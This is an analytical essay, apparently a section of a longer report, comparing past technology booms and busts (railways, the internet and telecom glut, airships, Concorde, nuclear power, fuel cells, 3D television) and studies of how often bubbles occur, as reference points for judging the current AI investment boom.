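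A fairer measure is the share of equipped capacity that was carrying traffic. One analyst put it at 5–15% for internet networks at the end of 2002. Networks needed some of the spare capacity, because internet traffic can peak at three or four times its normal level. A network running at 15% of capacity might reach 60% at its busiest, which leaves a sensible margin, but one running at 5% would rarely exceed 20%. Established carriers were usually nearer the top of the range and newcomers nearer the bottom. This may explain why some analysts quoted in Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms* in February 2002 doubted there was a glut and thought most routes between big cities were filling up.

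Companies had also built long-distance cables without enough local lines to connect customers to them. The cables sat idle while many homes and offices had no fast connection, and some companies building local lines ran out of money before they could reach those customers.

The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, and most long-distance data carriers went bankrupt. Other companies then bought their networks for very little. VSNL, an Indian carrier in the Tata group, paid $130 million for Tyco's worldwide undersea cable system. Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price* reports that the market had valued the system at more than $3 billion at the height of the boom. According to Light Reading's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*, another Indian company, Reliance, bought FLAG Telecom, which had gone bankrupt in April 2002 with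 over $1 billion of debt.

In the United States, Level 3 used $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett to start buying weaker rivals, though its own shares had lost more than 95% of their value. Nine years later it agreed to buy Global Crossing. Even then, the market leader in carrying internet traffic was worth only $2.7 billion, while T-Mobile, the fourth-largest American mobile network, was worth $39 billion (Woolley, 2011, *Internet's backbone fuses*). Competition had passed most of the gains from the fibre to the people who used it.

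### When the internet changed the economy

Neither crash interrupted the growth of the internet. Traffic in the United States doubled in 2001 and rose another 85% in 2002, and telephone companies' total revenue from services kept rising. Rounded estimates from the International Telecommunication Union and the US Census Bureau show the longer trend:

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
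| People online worldwide | 0.4 billion | 0.7 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Online share of US retail sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 16% |

When the Nasdaq hit bottom in 2002, shops had lost hardly any business to the internet. Online sales didn't reach a tenth of American retail sales until almost twenty years after the crash. Communication changed much sooner, with about half of American adults online by 2000.

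American productivity, measured as output per hour, grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, by nearly 3% a year from then until about 2004, and by about 1.5% a year again until 2019. The faster growth began before most people were online, continued through the crash, and ended before smartphones and streaming video became common. Nine years of growth at the extra 1.5 percentage points would have left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

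It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the internet. Much of the early improvement was in making computers. *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, 1999), a Commerce Department report, found that between 1990 and 1997 output per worker grew by 10.4% a year in industries that produced information technology but only 0.5% in other industries. Gains later spread to businesses that used the technology, such as shops and wholesalers, but many of these already relied on private computer networks before the web. But people get search, email and maps without paying, so national income largely leaves out their value, as it left out the time that trains saved Victorian passengers.

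### Promises of the boom

Some of the boldest forecasts in the late 1990s of how much people would use the internet proved accurate. Most of the forecasts in the table come from the two Commerce Department reports, which collected them from private analysts. The outcomes after 1999 are rounded.

| Promise | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail sales of $7 billion by 2000 (made in 1997) | Probably passed in 1998 | Kept early |
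| Online retail sales of $40–80 billion by 2002 (1999) | About $45 billion | Kept on time |
| A billion people online by 2005 (1998) | About a billion | Kept on time |
| Online trade between businesses of $1.3 trillion by 2003 (1998) | Over $1 trillion, but much of it on private networks older than the web | Unclear |
| Fast internet everywhere from hundreds of satellites by 2002 (1998) | SpaceX's Starlink began public service in 2020 | Kept about two decades late |
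| Groceries ordered online (Webvan, 1999) | Webvan failed in 2001; the habit became common around 2020 | Kept late |
| Growth of at least a million times in five years (O'Dell, 2000) | Doubling each year gives 32 times | Never kept |
| The end of traditional shops (eToys, around 2000) | Shops still made more than 80% of US retail sales in 2024 | Not kept |

The list is a selection, so the proportion of promises kept means little. It does show that the same technology could meet some promises and not others. An investor could have predicted online sales correctly in 1999 and still lost almost all the money they put into eToys, because they also needed to predict which company would make the sales and whether it would profit from them.

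Satellite internet and online groceries also show that a technology can seem to have failed for years. Anyone listing failed technologies in 2005 could reasonably have included both. The satellite company Iridium, which offered telephone calls rather than fast internet, had attracted about $6 billion of investment when it went bankrupt in August 1999. Its buyers paid $25 million. In groceries, FreshDirect was already selling online in New York in 2005. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, describes how FreshDirect expanded slowly and concentrated on redesigning its supply chain, while Webvan had tried to be first everywhere.

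### What the sceptics got right

The most accurate sceptics disputed specific claims. Odlyzko accepted that the internet was important, and he called even a yearly doubling of traffic unprecedented. He objected to a particular claimed rate of traffic growth and to the belief that society now moved on "Internet time". He wrote that new internet products, except the web and browsers, still took about a decade to spread widely. The outcomes in the table mostly support his view.

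Other people doubted the internet itself. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and mocked the idea that people would soon shop online. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996, and ate his column in public when it didn't. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

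Stoll correctly described the internet of 1995, which had no trusted way to pay and very little to buy, but he wrongly treated these defects as permanent. Krugman's forecast is harder to judge. It was plainly wrong about how people live and work, but it has some support on productivity, because growth slowed again at about the time he had named. Still, if the internet caused even a quarter of the earlier 14% gain, its effect was far larger than anything people attribute to fax machines.

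Scepticism about business models had a mixed record too. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users. According to Odlyzko, people in 2000 widely believed that neither online search nor online advertising could be a good business. Google then combined the two and became one of the most profitable companies in the world. Critics were right that most dot-coms had no idea how to make money, but this was weak evidence that nobody would find a way.

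Doubts about AI can be narrow or broad in the same way. A calculation like Odlyzko's, applied to the forecasts used to justify new data centres, would be a warning only to investors. Someone who lists what current AI systems can't do may be in Stoll's position, and needs a reason to think the defects will last.

### Whether the crash mattered to the internet

The telecoms bubble left behind cheap bandwidth, which helped anyone who sent data over long distances. The new owners of undersea cables could charge low prices because they had paid so little for them. But much of the fibre may never have carried anything, which weakens the popular defence that investors paid for cables everyone else later used. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion that the network engineer Dave Täht started, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko gave his impression that companies left much of the fibre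 from around 2000 unused because better fibre came onto the market. They did run the new fibre through some of the empty ducts. He stressed that he lacked solid data and asked members of the list for some. In 2008 he had judged that about $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre was wasted, apart from some indirect benefits.

Evidence from before the crash also suggests that spare capacity does little to speed up use. Switzerland's academic network had a badly congested link to the United States in late 1998, and in December its operators tripled the link's capacity. Traffic rose briefly, then returned to its usual growth path. It grew by an average of 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, through this and several later expansions. If people's habits and the available services determine how fast traffic grows, a glut of cable shouldn't have changed that growth much. This is only one network,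 though, and its academic users may have behaved differently from households, which were still waiting for fast local connections.

The crash may instead have delayed the internet by reducing investment in it. New commitments to venture capital funds for internet companies fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Initial public offerings of internet companies backed by venture capital remained rare until late 2004. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that investors overreacted, withholding money from good projects as well as bad ones because they couldn't tell whether venture capitalists had abandoned "get big fast". This probably delayed some useful services. The bankruptcies may also have slowed the spread of fast local connections, which the network builders could no longer afford to install.

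The evidence that the crash delayed the internet is mainly reduced funding, not services that demonstrably came late, and nobody can observe how the internet would have grown without the crash. Traffic, users and online sales grew steadily, which suggests that any overall effect was small compared with the growth already under way. Odlyzko thinks that the dot-coms were still a bargain for society, and that Yahoo alone was worth more than all the silly and fraudulent failures had cost. His estimate compares one company's value with other companies' losses, so it can't show that society needed a bubble to get Yahoo, which began in 1994, before the boom.

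## Technologies that did not meet their promises

Railways and the internet recovered from their crashes and spread, but sceptics about AI point to technologies that fell short of their promoters' claims despite years of work and a great deal of money. These cases differ more than the sceptics suggest. Passenger airships were dangerous and slow, Concorde flew well but cost too much, and nuclear power still supplies 9% of the world's electricity.

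### Passenger airships

In 1924 the British government approved a three-year programme to connect the empire by airship. It was to cost £1.4 million and end in January 1927 with a flight to Karachi. A subsidiary of the engineering company Vickers would build one 100-passenger ship, the R.100, and the Air Ministry's own works would build another, the R.101. *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007) covers the programme in its account of British government projects that went wrong. Myddelton thinks governments are bad at commercial ventures, but he chose only failures, so the book can't show how often such projects fail.

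The R.101 was much too heavy. The specification called for 60 tons of useful lift, the weight an airship can carry beyond its own, but the R.101 managed only 35. Engineers added a section with an extra gasbag, which raised the lift to 49. The captain then wanted a 48-hour trial in bad weather, with at least six hours at full speed. He got 17 hours in calm air and no full-speed run, because the air minister, Lord Thomson, wanted to fly to India and be back for a conference on 20 October 1930. The ship left on 4 October, crashed in northern France that night and burned, killing Thomson and 47 of the other 53 people on board.

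By then the programme had taken six and a half years and cost £2.4 million. The R.100 had flown to Canada that summer in 78 hours, half the time any other transport took from London to Montreal, but it carried only seven passengers. It never flew again. According to Myddelton, neither ship could have carried more than 25 passengers on a journey of 1,500 miles or more.

The German airship Graf Zeppelin covered 1.7 million kilometres without injuring anyone, at a time when flying from London to Singapore by aeroplane took eight days and 22 stops. In 1937 another German airship, the Hindenburg, caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* blames the newsreel of the fire, rather than the death toll, for ending the airship, since most people on board survived and many transport accidents have killed more. But it accepts that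 better aeroplanes would have replaced airships anyway. Airships had to fly low to save lifting gas, and wind made their journey times unpredictable. The R.100, for example, averaged 42 mph on the way to Canada and 58 mph on the way back.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together. The Engineer's *This week in 1962* quotes the magazine's report from that December, which expected a first flight in 1966 and aircraft ready for service in 1970. Concorde first flew in 1969 and began carrying passengers in January 1976. Ministers gave Parliament these estimates of the development cost, which Hansard (1974) records:

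| Date of estimate | In money of the day (£ million) | In 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

Inflation accounts for almost half of the last figure. Without it, the cost rose about 3.6 times. British Treasury officials reportedly used to multiply the project's estimates by pi, which turned out to be slightly too low.

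The forecasts of Concorde's sales were even less accurate. The British and French governments hoped to recover their costs by selling 150 to 200 aircraft, and by 1967 airlines had put down small deposits on 74. A manufacturer's report in 1968 predicted at least 200 to 250 sales, even if governments banned supersonic flight over land, and the committee in charge was still using that figure in 1972. By then Boeing had introduced the 747, which carried three times as many people as Concorde. British Airways calculated in 1974 that a seat on Concorde cost more than three times as much per mile as one on a 747. By 1978 the manufacturers had built 16 Concordes for service and sold nine, all to the state airlines of Britain and France. Myddelton puts the two countries' total loss at about £9.6 billion in 2007 prices.

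Britain wanted to abandon Concorde at least four times and France at least three, but never at the same time. The treaty had no exit clause that British ministers trusted, and their lawyers warned that withdrawing might mean £200 million in damages. Continued funding for over a decade was therefore poor evidence that anyone still believed the sales forecasts.

Concorde met its main technical promise. It could fly from London to New York in under three hours, and it carried almost a million passengers in its first ten years. British Airways eventually made money flying it, after the state had written off the purchase price. But because of its sonic boom, it had to fly below the speed of sound over Europe, which limited it mostly to ocean routes. One crashed outside Paris in 2000, killing 113 people, and the last passenger flight was in October 2003.

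### Nuclear power

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry have since claimed that Strauss was thinking of fusion rather than fission, the reaction used in every nuclear plant operating today. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked Strauss a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the prediction.

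Strauss also told the writers that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry rejected the idea at once, so it is unfair to treat the slogan as the industry's promise. The president of a Cleveland power company called it a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up 20% of the bill, for example, free fuel saves the customer only 20%, because the customer still has to pay for the power station and the wires.

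In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The energy scientist Vaclav Smil, in *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006), gives the actual figure as 81.5 gigawatts, while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives 98. Both figures are less than a tenth of the forecast.

Nuclear power fell short of its promise mainly because of cost. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, report that between the 1960s and the 2000s the construction cost per unit of nuclear capacity rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Designs kept changing, labour and materials became more expensive, and safety rules tightened, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Cooke (2023), in *No new nuclear golden age*, counts at least $50 billion spent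 since 2000 on efforts to revive the American industry. The Cato Institute's *Next nuclear renaissance* says that the revival promised around 2000 produced only a few orders, all of which went badly wrong. Cooke and the Cato Institute are both critics of the industry.

American Affairs argues that public alarm and regulators harmed nuclear power more than its technical defects, which it calls minor. China's experience gives this view some support. Construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor within six years, while American and French builders take roughly twice as long. So rising costs elsewhere weren't inevitable. But China's results depended on government involvement. Liu and colleagues credit standard designs, stable rules, domestically made parts and cheap state loans. In the Roosevelt Institute's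 *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*, one of these researchers calls the results mixed news for both optimists and pessimists.

Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), but their share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% because total supply grew faster. Someone who had expected nuclear power to run the world would call this a failure, but if nobody had made any promises, growing from nothing to 9% would look like a considerable success.

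### Fuel cells and 3D television

A fuel cell makes electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen, and its only exhaust is water. In the late 1990s the carmaker Daimler said it would bring hydrogen cars to market by 2004, and other manufacturers made similar announcements. Popular articles soon predicted that fuel-cell cars would be everywhere by 2010. Smil bet in 2006 that petrol and diesel engines would dominate for decades. According to the International Energy Agency, fewer than 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles were on the world's roads at the end of 2023, while people bought about 14 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars that year.

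Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after about ten years of hype, hydrogen researchers found it hard to raise money, particularly from private investors, and felt they were suffering for their own exaggerations. They note that electric cars were then entering their own hype. The two technologies were competing for the same use, and promoters oversold both. Only electric cars took off, so the hype was no help in choosing between them.

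Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, conclude that disappointment did most harm where high hopes had not yet produced stable institutions and long-term commitments. Hopes for stationary fuel cells, which supply power and heat to buildings, peaked in 2001 and then fell sharply, but development work mostly continued. People had lowered their expectations of particular products without giving up the larger goal of clean energy, and the field by then had its own networks and programmes. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, also found that some organisations were more sensitive than others to changing expectations. Development work can therefore largely continue after public enthusiasm collapses, as it did for neural networks in the second AI winter.

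Hydrogen may also have attracted more hype than other fuels because it needed new filling stations. Drivers don't want hydrogen cars until there are stations, and companies don't want to build stations until there are cars. Hybrid cars can use existing petrol stations. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares the two technologies and concludes that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. The amount of hype may therefore reflect how many other people have to invest before a product can work.

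The film *Avatar* was a huge success in cinemas from December 2009, and manufacturers put 3D televisions on sale within months. The market research firm DisplaySearch counted about 2 million sets shipped in 2010, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012. In 2013 the American sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel and the BBC suspended its 3D programmes, because few people were watching. By 2017 the big manufacturers had stopped making the sets. Viewers disliked wearing special glasses at home, and many had bought 3D only because it came with the better televisions, so the sales figures mostly reflected demand for new televisions rather than for 3D.

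### Smil's sorting of failures

In his 2023 book *Invention and Innovation*, Smil divides nine disappointing inventions into three groups. Leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT and the refrigerant gases called CFCs were welcomed at first and later proved harmful. Airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight were expected to dominate their markets but didn't. People are still waiting for the third group, which consists of trains in vacuum tubes (the "hyperloop"), cereals that take their own nitrogen from the air, and nuclear fusion.

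The technologies in the first group worked, so they don't belong in a list of technologies that came to nothing. Leaded petrol and CFCs sold and spread around the world, and American Affairs cites an estimate that DDT saved 500 million lives. Governments restricted them because of side effects, though not always the obvious ones. Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* reports Smil's finding that the phase-out of leaded petrol in the 1970s had more to do with smog than with fears about lead. These cases are useful to someone who expects AI to succeed and do harm, not to a sceptic who expects it to disappoint.

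Kirkus Reviews summarises Smil's explanation for the second group as competition from cheaper and less dangerous alternatives. That is right for airships but fits nuclear power less well, since air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. It also makes little sense to group nuclear power, which has record output, with two industries that have stopped carrying passengers. The three share only a gap between expectations and results, and the size of that gap depends partly on how much their promoters promised. A technology whose promoters made modest claims could achieve less than nuclear power and never appear on such a list.

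Which technologies belong in the third group depends on when someone makes the list. The book's cover shows an 1829 cartoon by William Heath that mocks inventors' fantasies, including a vacuum tube to Bengal. American Affairs points out that almost everything else in the picture, including aeroplanes and motor cars, existed within a century. Its reviewer asks how anyone in 1829 could have known that the tube would be the exception. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, one of the best engineers of the age, didn't know this when he built part of a railway in the 1840s that used air pressure in a tube to push the trains. He gave it up when the leather seals failed.

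More recent judgements have quickly become outdated. We Make Money Not Art's review of *Invention and Innovation* repeats the book's observation that AI had not put autonomous cars on the streets. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities.

Solar power is an even better example, because Smil himself doubted it. In 2006 he mocked the physicist Amory Lovins for predicting in 1976 that small-scale renewable energy would meet 30% of American energy needs by 2000. The actual share was a tenth of that. Smil also noted that the price of silicon for solar panels had more than doubled, and he dismissed "simplistic notions" of exponentially falling costs. He was right that Lovins's forecast had failed, but panel prices then fell by about 90% in the 2010s. By 2024 wind and solar together supplied around 15% of the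 world's electricity, well above nuclear power's share.

It is still unclear whether fusion and virtual reality will meet their promises. In August 1955 Strauss called fusion power a "very" long-range prospect, while the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that same month that scientists would control it within two decades. By Smil's count, governments and companies had spent $200 billion on fusion research by 2020. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more fusion energy from a pellet (3.15 megajoules) than the laser light had delivered to it (2.05 megajoules), although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Bhabha's forecast failed decades ago, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

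Virtual reality seemed to have failed by 1996, when Nintendo had dropped its Virtual Boy headset after less than a year. By early 2023 Meta had sold about 20 million Quest headsets, which would be respectable sales for a games console. But Meta had promised a virtual world where people would work and meet, and its virtual and augmented reality division lost over $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. Counting these two technologies as failures means forecasting that they won't succeed later, which is awkward if the reference class is supposed to provide a forecast about AI.

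### Five tests

Comparing the failures with railways and the internet suggests five questions to ask about a hyped technology.

1. Does it work outside demonstrations? The R.101 had never flown at full speed in bad weather until the night it crashed.
2. Do users keep paying without a subsidy? No airline outside its makers' control bought Concorde.
3. Is its cost falling? Solar panels became much cheaper as factories made more of them, and American reactors became more expensive.
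4. Is it free of any known physical, cost or safety limit that would keep it small? Wind and weight held back airships, and the sonic boom held back Concorde.
5. Is its use spreading across many activities? Railways carried passengers, coal, livestock and post, while 3D television remained a way to watch films.

The table applies them to four technologies. The date for nuclear power is the year of the American forecast of 1,200 gigawatts, and the date for Concorde is its first year of service.

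| Test | Railways, 1845 | Internet, 2000 | Concorde, 1976 | US nuclear power, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works outside demonstrations | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Users pay without subsidy | Pass | Mixed: households paid for access, but investors were covering many websites' losses | Fail | Mixed: customers paid for the power, but the state funded research and capped liability for accidents |
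| Cost falling | Fail: about £35,000 a mile, as in 1844 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No known limit | Pass | Pass | Fail: noise and fuel use | Fail: severe accidents and the cost of preventing them |
| Spreading across activities | Pass | Pass | Fail | Mixed: one product, electricity, with countless uses |

Railways and the internet come out well ahead, as they should. The details are less reassuring.

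Railways fail the cost test, yet they became one of the most valuable technologies of the century. Perhaps the test should measure the cost to the user, since a train was already cheaper than a first-class seat on a stagecoach, but anyone who knows the outcome can adjust a test to fit it. If the cost per passenger mile counts for railways, supporters of nuclear power could ask to count the cost of running a reactor, which has been low and stable, but not the cost of building it.

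Applied early, the subsidy test would have rejected some technologies that later succeeded. The American government paid for the internet's main network until the mid-1990s. Solar power depended on subsidies in 2006, and it would also have failed on cost, because the price of silicon was rising. A subsidy can keep a hopeless product on the market or support a good one until it becomes cheap, and in the early years the accounts look much the same. Investors' money can have the same effect, as it did at eToys.

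Applying these tests to 3D television would have led to the opposite mistake. In 2012 the sets worked in ordinary living rooms, people were buying them without a subsidy, prices were falling, and the technology faced no physical limit. It would have clearly failed only the last test. The second test is useful only if it measures how much people use a product after they buy it. Shipments grew nearly 20-fold in two years, but that didn't show how much people used the sets.

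Nuclear power scores only slightly better than Concorde, though it achieved far more. The tests seem to identify technologies that spread through the whole economy, but they do little to distinguish between other technologies that vanish and those that settle into a large, permanent role. The result also depends on the country. Nuclear power would pass the cost test in China since 2000, and it is hardly marginal in France, where it supplies about two thirds of the electricity.

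The tests can also fail when applied too early. Most of Concorde's failures in the table were visible by 1976, but the governments had to decide in 1962, before anyone had built the aircraft or could observe its costs or customers. An observer would still have misjudged airships in August 1930, when the R.100 had just flown across the Atlantic and back.

And the tests are no help to investors. Railways passed four of the five in 1845, just before their shares crashed.

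### Tests chosen with hindsight

Tests drawn up after the outcomes are known look better than they are. If a coin toss decided whether each of the four technologies passed a test, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that both successes passed and both disappointments failed. With twenty such tests, the chance that at least one sorts all four technologies correctly is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. There are plausible reasons why each of the five tests above should matter, but four cases can't show that they work, especially when the same cases suggested the tests.

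Only the fourth test sorts every case in the table correctly, but it is also the most open to hindsight. A sceptic in 1845 could have named steep hills, hostile landowners and the price of iron as limits on railways, much as Clifford Stoll mistook the internet's early defects for permanent ones. The table omits these obstacles because people overcame them. It lists the sonic boom, although Concorde's planners knew about it and still expected to sell 200 aircraft.

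A fair test would choose cases without regard to how they turned out and define "pass" before anyone looked at the evidence. The judges should see only what people knew at a fixed date, ideally with the technologies' names removed, though some, such as the supersonic airliner, would be hard to disguise.

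## Counts of technology booms and busts

The case histories can't show how often busts happen, because people chose most of them for how they turned out. A few researchers and journalists have counted outcomes across dozens or hundreds of technologies. Some started with important innovations and looked for crashes in share prices. Others started with technologies then in fashion and checked what became of them. One count suggests that busts are normal for successful technologies, and another that most technologies never recover from a bust. These findings can both be true because the counts cover different groups of technologies.

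### Share prices after major innovations

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu et al., 2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 73% of cases, or about 37, it found a bubble, which it defined as a rapid rise and then a decline in the share prices of the companies behind an innovation after it went on sale. The paper used statistical tests to identify bubbles. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on hindsight, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (INFORMS, 2018), a press release from the journal's publisher.

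Bubbles were larger when an innovation differed more from existing products, when more of the public had heard of it, and when it had indirect network effects. An innovation has indirect network effects if it becomes more valuable as other companies make products that work with it, as smartphones did when developers wrote more apps. AI seems to have all three features, so on this evidence a large bubble in AI shares would be unsurprising.

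The shares did better than the market from the start of the bubble to its end. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $150, while the rest of the market rises by 20%. An investor who held it throughout has beaten the market by 30 percentage points, but one who bought at the top has lost half their money. If shares end up well above where they started, part of the rise was probably justified. Some of these episodes may therefore not have been bubbles in the stricter sense of prices that later earnings never supported.

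The companies also raised money by selling new shares during the bubbles, and raised more in larger bubbles. This gives some support to Morck's idea that manias pay for innovation, though companies can waste money they raise cheaply.

The 73% figure has several weaknesses. Many of the companies sold other products, so their shares may have risen and fallen for unrelated reasons. The figure would also be less impressive if the same tests often found bubbles at companies with no major innovation. If the 51 cases are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

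For a forecast about AI, the bigger problem is selection on the outcome, since the sample includes only major innovations. More radical innovations in the sample had larger bubbles, but this doesn't show that a very large bubble is a good sign. A radical, well-publicised product that turned out to be useless might have had an equally large bubble, and it would not be in the sample.

### Why some innovations had no bubble

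Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know what causes bubbles, so they needed to include innovations that had none. They took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from research on long waves in economic growth. Aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio had bubbles, while lasers, polyester and FM radio also became big businesses but without a bubble.

The sample can help explain why aeroplanes had a bubble and lasers didn't. But it too contains only important innovations, so it can't show whether a bubble makes a technology more likely to succeed.

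Goldfarb and Kirsch propose four factors that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit from a technology and how. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America broadcast programmes to sell its radio sets. Nobody knew whether the money would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmitters, and investors could find a hopeful story about each. The telephone left less room for competing stories because the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, which shut out his rivals.

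The second factor is the presence of "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on one technology. Without them, people can't easily invest in that technology. The third factor is a story that leads many people to the same belief at about the same time. Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, and 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public afterward. It was harder to tell an exciting story about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. The last factor is an influx of inexperienced investors, who are most likely to buy into products they can see and use.

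Part of this theory is true by definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and they reserve "bubble" for episodes that had both novice investors and an identifiable story. The part that can be tested is whether novices and stories also predict the rises and falls themselves.

Goldfarb and Kirsch tested the theory on cases they had not used to develop it. After settling on the four factors, they applied them to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, keyhole surgery and liquid crystal displays. But they already knew what had happened to internet shares, which could have influenced how much uncertainty or excitement they saw in the record.

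Their most useful evidence may be a comparison of electric lighting in two cities. On 29 April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. No bubble followed in Cleveland. Wealthy local businessmen who knew Brush financed his company. They mostly planned to keep their shares rather than resell them, and few other people had a chance to buy any. Swindlers made perhaps forty attempts to raise money for dubious lighting companies in the city, but there is little sign that they raised much.

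In London, a company set up to sell Brush's system led to several "little Brushes", each with the exclusive right to supply lighting in its area. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, the value of the main Brush company's shares fell by £600,000 in three days of trading.

The rules of the London Stock Exchange made this kind of speculation easy. Traders settled their accounts every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. In New York, traders had to settle the next day. London also charged lower commissions and would list any company whose shares people wanted to trade, while New York preferred large ones.

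If the same lamps produced a bubble in London and none in Cleveland, the bubble can't be strong evidence about the lamps. Goldfarb and Kirsch warn that no single comparison should convince anyone, and the two cities differed in many other ways. But unlike the other evidence on busts, this comparison holds the technology constant.

The crash may have delayed electric lighting in Britain. Parliament passed a restrictive lighting law with the support of the gas companies, and London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had it. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the crash caused, since the gas companies would presumably have fought electric light anyway.

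Goldfarb applied the four factors to AI in a 2025 Wired article by Brian Merchant, giving it an 8 on the book's scale of 0 to 8, where 8 means a bubble is most likely. Merchant considered aviation and broadcast radio two of the closest parallels, because both combined great uncertainty with a powerful story, and small investors could buy shares in both.

This is a forecast about share prices. Aviation and radio shares crashed in 1929, but both technologies went on to change daily life, so a technology with a high score can still succeed. The score also doesn't predict when a crash will come. An investor might have recognised all four factors on the day Netscape went public in August 1995. The Nasdaq then rose fivefold, and at its low in 2002 it was still 18% higher than on that day.

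### Booms that needed construction

In the largest count, William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that involved building physical infrastructure or factories. Warren and Gildea reported in the investment and technology newsletter Exponential View on 30 November 2026 that three in four of these booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

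The median fall of 58% covers only the booms that went bust. If three quarters of booms go bust, and half of those busts are at least that deep, about three booms in eight end in a fall of 58% or more. The Nasdaq's 77% fall was worse than the median bust. A share that has fallen by 58% must rise by 138% to return to its peak.

Gildea's sample is closer to AI than the academic ones in one respect, because the AI boom also depends on construction, in this case of data centres. The sample is also broader, so the three-in-four figure doesn't only describe technologies that succeeded. The busts include American nuclear power in the 1970s, which fell far short of its promise, as well as the bicycle makers of the 1890s, whose product succeeded.

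The count combines technologies that succeeded with ones that disappointed, but forecasting whether AI will matter requires separate figures for the two groups. Old failures are also easy to miss, because a technology that attracted little money in the eighteenth century may have left no record.

Warren and Gildea point out two things AI has in common with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that focus purely on AI, which is one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors, and outsiders are funding much of the construction, often through loans. The main difference they see is that companies in past busts built more than they had paying customers for, which AI companies had not yet done.

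### Gartner's hype cycles

Goldfarb and Kirsch, like Sorescu and colleagues, looked back at innovations they already knew to be important. The consultancy Gartner has published its hype cycle charts since 1995, and its analysts placed each technology on the curve without knowing how it would turn out, so the old charts are useful as lists of hyped technologies that include many failures.

The bust in these charts is the trough, when early users report poor performance and low returns, according to Gartner. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* reports that Gartner's analysts use share prices, media mentions and client enquiries to judge how confident people are in a technology. A trough can therefore combine a fall in share prices with a loss of interest and disappointing performance.

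The venture capitalist Michael Mullany found no useful review of how past hype cycle charts had held up, so he compared 20 years of them for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart had mixed outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

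Mullany found that few technologies moved through an identifiable hype cycle. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary on a computer networking blog, lists some of the article's other lessons: many technologies die, some make progress while nobody is paying attention, and people failed to notice major technologies even as they became mainstream. So the charts show which technologies were fashionable, and are only a partial record of which were important.

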